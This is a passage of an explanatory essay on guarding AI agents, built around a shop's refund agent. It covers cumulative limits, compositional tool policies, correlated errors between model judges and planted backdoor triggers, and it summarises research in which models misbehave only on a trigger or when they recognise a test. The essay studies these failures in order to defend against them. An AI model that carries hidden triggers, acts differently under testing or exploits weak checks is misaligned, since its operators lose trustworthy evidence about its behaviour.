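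1. She writes that the lamp arrived broken. The agent sends a replacement worth $180, the first for this item, so the guard allows it.
2. She complains about the delay. The agent gives her $20 of credit, which is within the limit.
3. She writes that she has given up and wants her money back. The agent refunds $180, which doesn't exceed the price paid.

The customer now has a working lamp, $20 of credit and a full refund. The shop has given her $380 of value for a $180 order, and no tool call broke a rule. The shop actually needed compensation for an order never to exceed its price by more than $20, but none of the three rules includes that limit.

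The remedy is a rule over the order's whole history. The guard keeps one running total for all three tools and allows a new payment, credit or replacement of value x only if

total + x ≤ price + 20

After the second email, the total has reached the $200 limit, so the guard blocks the refund. It can return a message instructing the agent to ask for the replacement back first. The proof is the same as for the daily refund limit, and it holds whatever the model does.

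But the customer can spread her claims over several orders. A budget for each customer would stop that, but she could then open several accounts. Every total covers some unit, such as an order, a customer or a day, and someone can get around it by spreading the harm over several units. The daily total for the whole shop is the hardest to get around, because there is only one shop, but it is also the loosest.

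A running total also protects against accidental repeat payments, which an agent may make if the confirmation of the first payment gets lost. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Conventional programs attach a key to each request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. An agent's model writes the request again for each attempt, so a key derived from the original text may not match the second version. A total for each order doesn't depend on the wording, so it blocks a second full refund for the $180 lamp, although a partial refund of $50 could still go through twice.

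An agent can leak data by combining tools that each pass their own security checks. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests, which together let an agent send an internal document to an outside server. The paper also cites a study of 20 agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when the agent used several tools. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AgentSpec, whose hand-written rules check one tool call at a time. AgentSpec doesn't respond to an attack if each call satisfies its rules.

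Schneider and colleagues propose a guard that combines the policies of all the tools in a session and keeps the strictest requirement. Once the agent has handled confidential data, the whole session counts as confidential, and adding a tool can only tighten the rules. The guard has to check all the tools together rather than in pairs. If one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

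This strictness rules out most combinations of tools. In a test of every combination of 16 tool policies, the default version of the guard blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser version, which lets a tool handle data more sensitive than its own classification allows as long as the data stays inside the organisation, blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures count possible combinations rather than real tasks, so they don't show how much useful work an organisation would lose, but a guard that rejects more than half of all triples will probably block useful work often.

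History rules can't cover a harm that nobody has described, and some harms build up where the guard can't observe them. *AGATE* (2026), which tracks where an agent's data came from, notes that a check on tool calls may not detect what later programs or remote services do as a result. Driving has fewer such cases, though a robotaxi can block an ambulance through a series of lawful manoeuvres. The main harm on the road is a collision, which engineers can express as a distance between two objects, but no single quantity captures the main harms an office agent can cause.

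### A second model as checker

When a requirement is too vague to check with code, developers often ask a second language model to check the first. Suppose the refund agent wrongly reports damage in one email in 1,000, and the second model would make the same mistake equally often on its own. If their errors were independent, both would make it in about one email in a million.

For two models with the same error rate p, the earlier formula for the chance that both fail becomes

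P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation by asking models which of two responses was better. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three strong models from different companies, the average was 0.56. With that correlation, the refund agent and its checker would both be wrong about once in 1,800 emails. The second model would prevent a little under half of the wrong refunds, where the independent calculation promised 99.9%.

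This is only an illustration, because the three models were wrong in about 8% of cases, and nobody has measured how errors correlate at an error rate of one in 1,000. At 8%, the formula predicts that two models are wrong together about 7.4 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, which is close to the factor of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues found.

They also express the result as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a panel of n correlated ones:

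n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three strong models are worth only 1.4. Other studies find similar dependence:

| Study | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 71 on one set of multiple-choice questions | When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance |
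| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 from seven model families | The panel was worth about two independent judges, and its unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 on legal questions | A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the panel that Kohli tested, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Smarter ways of combining the models' votes made little difference.

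In contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap between the errors of three leading models that checked whether agents' work met written requirements. The overlap was 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, because some models were too strict and others too lenient. This is encouraging for checkers that make different kinds of mistakes, but low overlap doesn't mean the errors are independent. If two checkers each made independent errors on 10% of items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong.

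Engineers can measure shared errors instead of assuming there are none, by counting how often both models are wrong on a set of cases with trusted answers. They can also choose a checker that makes different errors from the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and that the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. Even so, the formula's version for unequal error rates suggests that a strong model and a small one would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two strong models. But the small model would wrongly object to about 30% of all decisions, so a person would have to settle many false alarms.

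A checker with a different source of information is better still. Two models that read the same email can be misled by the same sentence, whereas a courier's damage record doesn't depend on how the customer worded the email. People assessing the checks on an agent's decision should count the separate sources of information behind them rather than the number of checks that agree.

Correlated errors also occur in other systems. The independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on some of the same inputs, and two camera networks can miss the same pedestrian. But engineers can add radar to a car, and radar works on different physical principles from a camera. Language models used to check one another usually receive the same text and were trained on much of the same writing.

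### The tested model and the deployed one

A test result applies only to the version tested, and language models change often. When Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, the new model did better on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, but slightly worse on a few, such as resistance to harmful instructions from the operator. On some security-related coding tasks, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Most customers would welcome this update, but a company whose safety argument relied on one of the measures that got worse would have lost part of its evidence.

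The software around a model can also change the result. Wang and colleagues searched 58 recorded runs of one agent system and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. If the shop's provider tightened such a filter, the refund agent could start to behave differently even though its model stayed the same. The tested version therefore has to include the instructions, the filters and the error-handling code.

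Tests can also differ from use in form. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that models that give safe answers in text don't necessarily make safe tool calls. To learn what an agent does with its tools, engineers have to test it with those tools. They also have to check that it uses them, since a model that never makes a tool call will pass any test for forbidden calls.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Earlier research, which *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) builds on, found that some models behaved well on ordinary prompts after corrective training but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data. A model might similarly respond to signs of a test, such as old dates or invented names. More tests with the same signs would not reveal how the model behaves without them.

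Clarke and colleagues studied planted triggers, which are features of an input that switch on a hidden behaviour. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German, so testing the lists alone would have revealed no problem. They then mixed in 100,000 harmless lists written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

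It seems odd that harmless data should strengthen the effect. In the first dataset, the name and the number task always appear together. Training can't separate them and mostly links German with the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The added lists show the same task without German, so the name becomes the only feature that explains the difference. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger switches on is

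L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c the number of harmless ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the harmless examples resemble the planted ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a and c set to illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and q set to 1, the model gives 3% for the planted lists alone and 76% for the mixture.

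The behaviour can also be harmful. In another experiment, the planted examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under a special instruction. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When the planted examples made up a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but was 4.5% under a normal one, about the same as before training. These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and they have not shown the effect in large models or in a model's initial training.

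For the shop, a planted trigger would be an unusual phrase that makes the model report damage. None of the 3,000 test emails would contain it, so the agent would pass, and anyone who knew the phrase could then use it in every email. The zero-failure rule doesn't protect against a change in the component or a change in the inputs, and this attack combines both.

Perception networks can also have hidden triggers. Clarke and colleagues planted one in a small network that reads handwritten digits, using 500 images with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". On the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never had a patch in that corner during training, the patch made the network answer "7" in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without that patch, this rose to 60.5%, while the network answered "7" for at most 0.3% of test images without the patch. A sticker on a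 road sign could be such a trigger for a car's camera. But a car maker usually decides when its own network changes, whereas the shop rents a model from another company and knows little about its training data. Recognising a test is also a greater concern with language models, because they can read and interpret the test's instructions and setting.

The shop can specify the model version in its contract and repeat the 3,000-email test before accepting a different version. Staff have already decided which of those customers were owed a refund, so code can do most of the comparison. The shop needs new emails only if it has used the old ones to choose between versions.

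Reviewing real refunds after they are paid helps catch an agent that behaves differently when tested. The agent can't treat those emails as a test, because staff don't choose which ones to review until after the refunds are paid. This review will also miss a planted trigger that nobody has used yet. Only the guard protects the shop in that case, because its daily limit applies to every model version and every trigger phrase.
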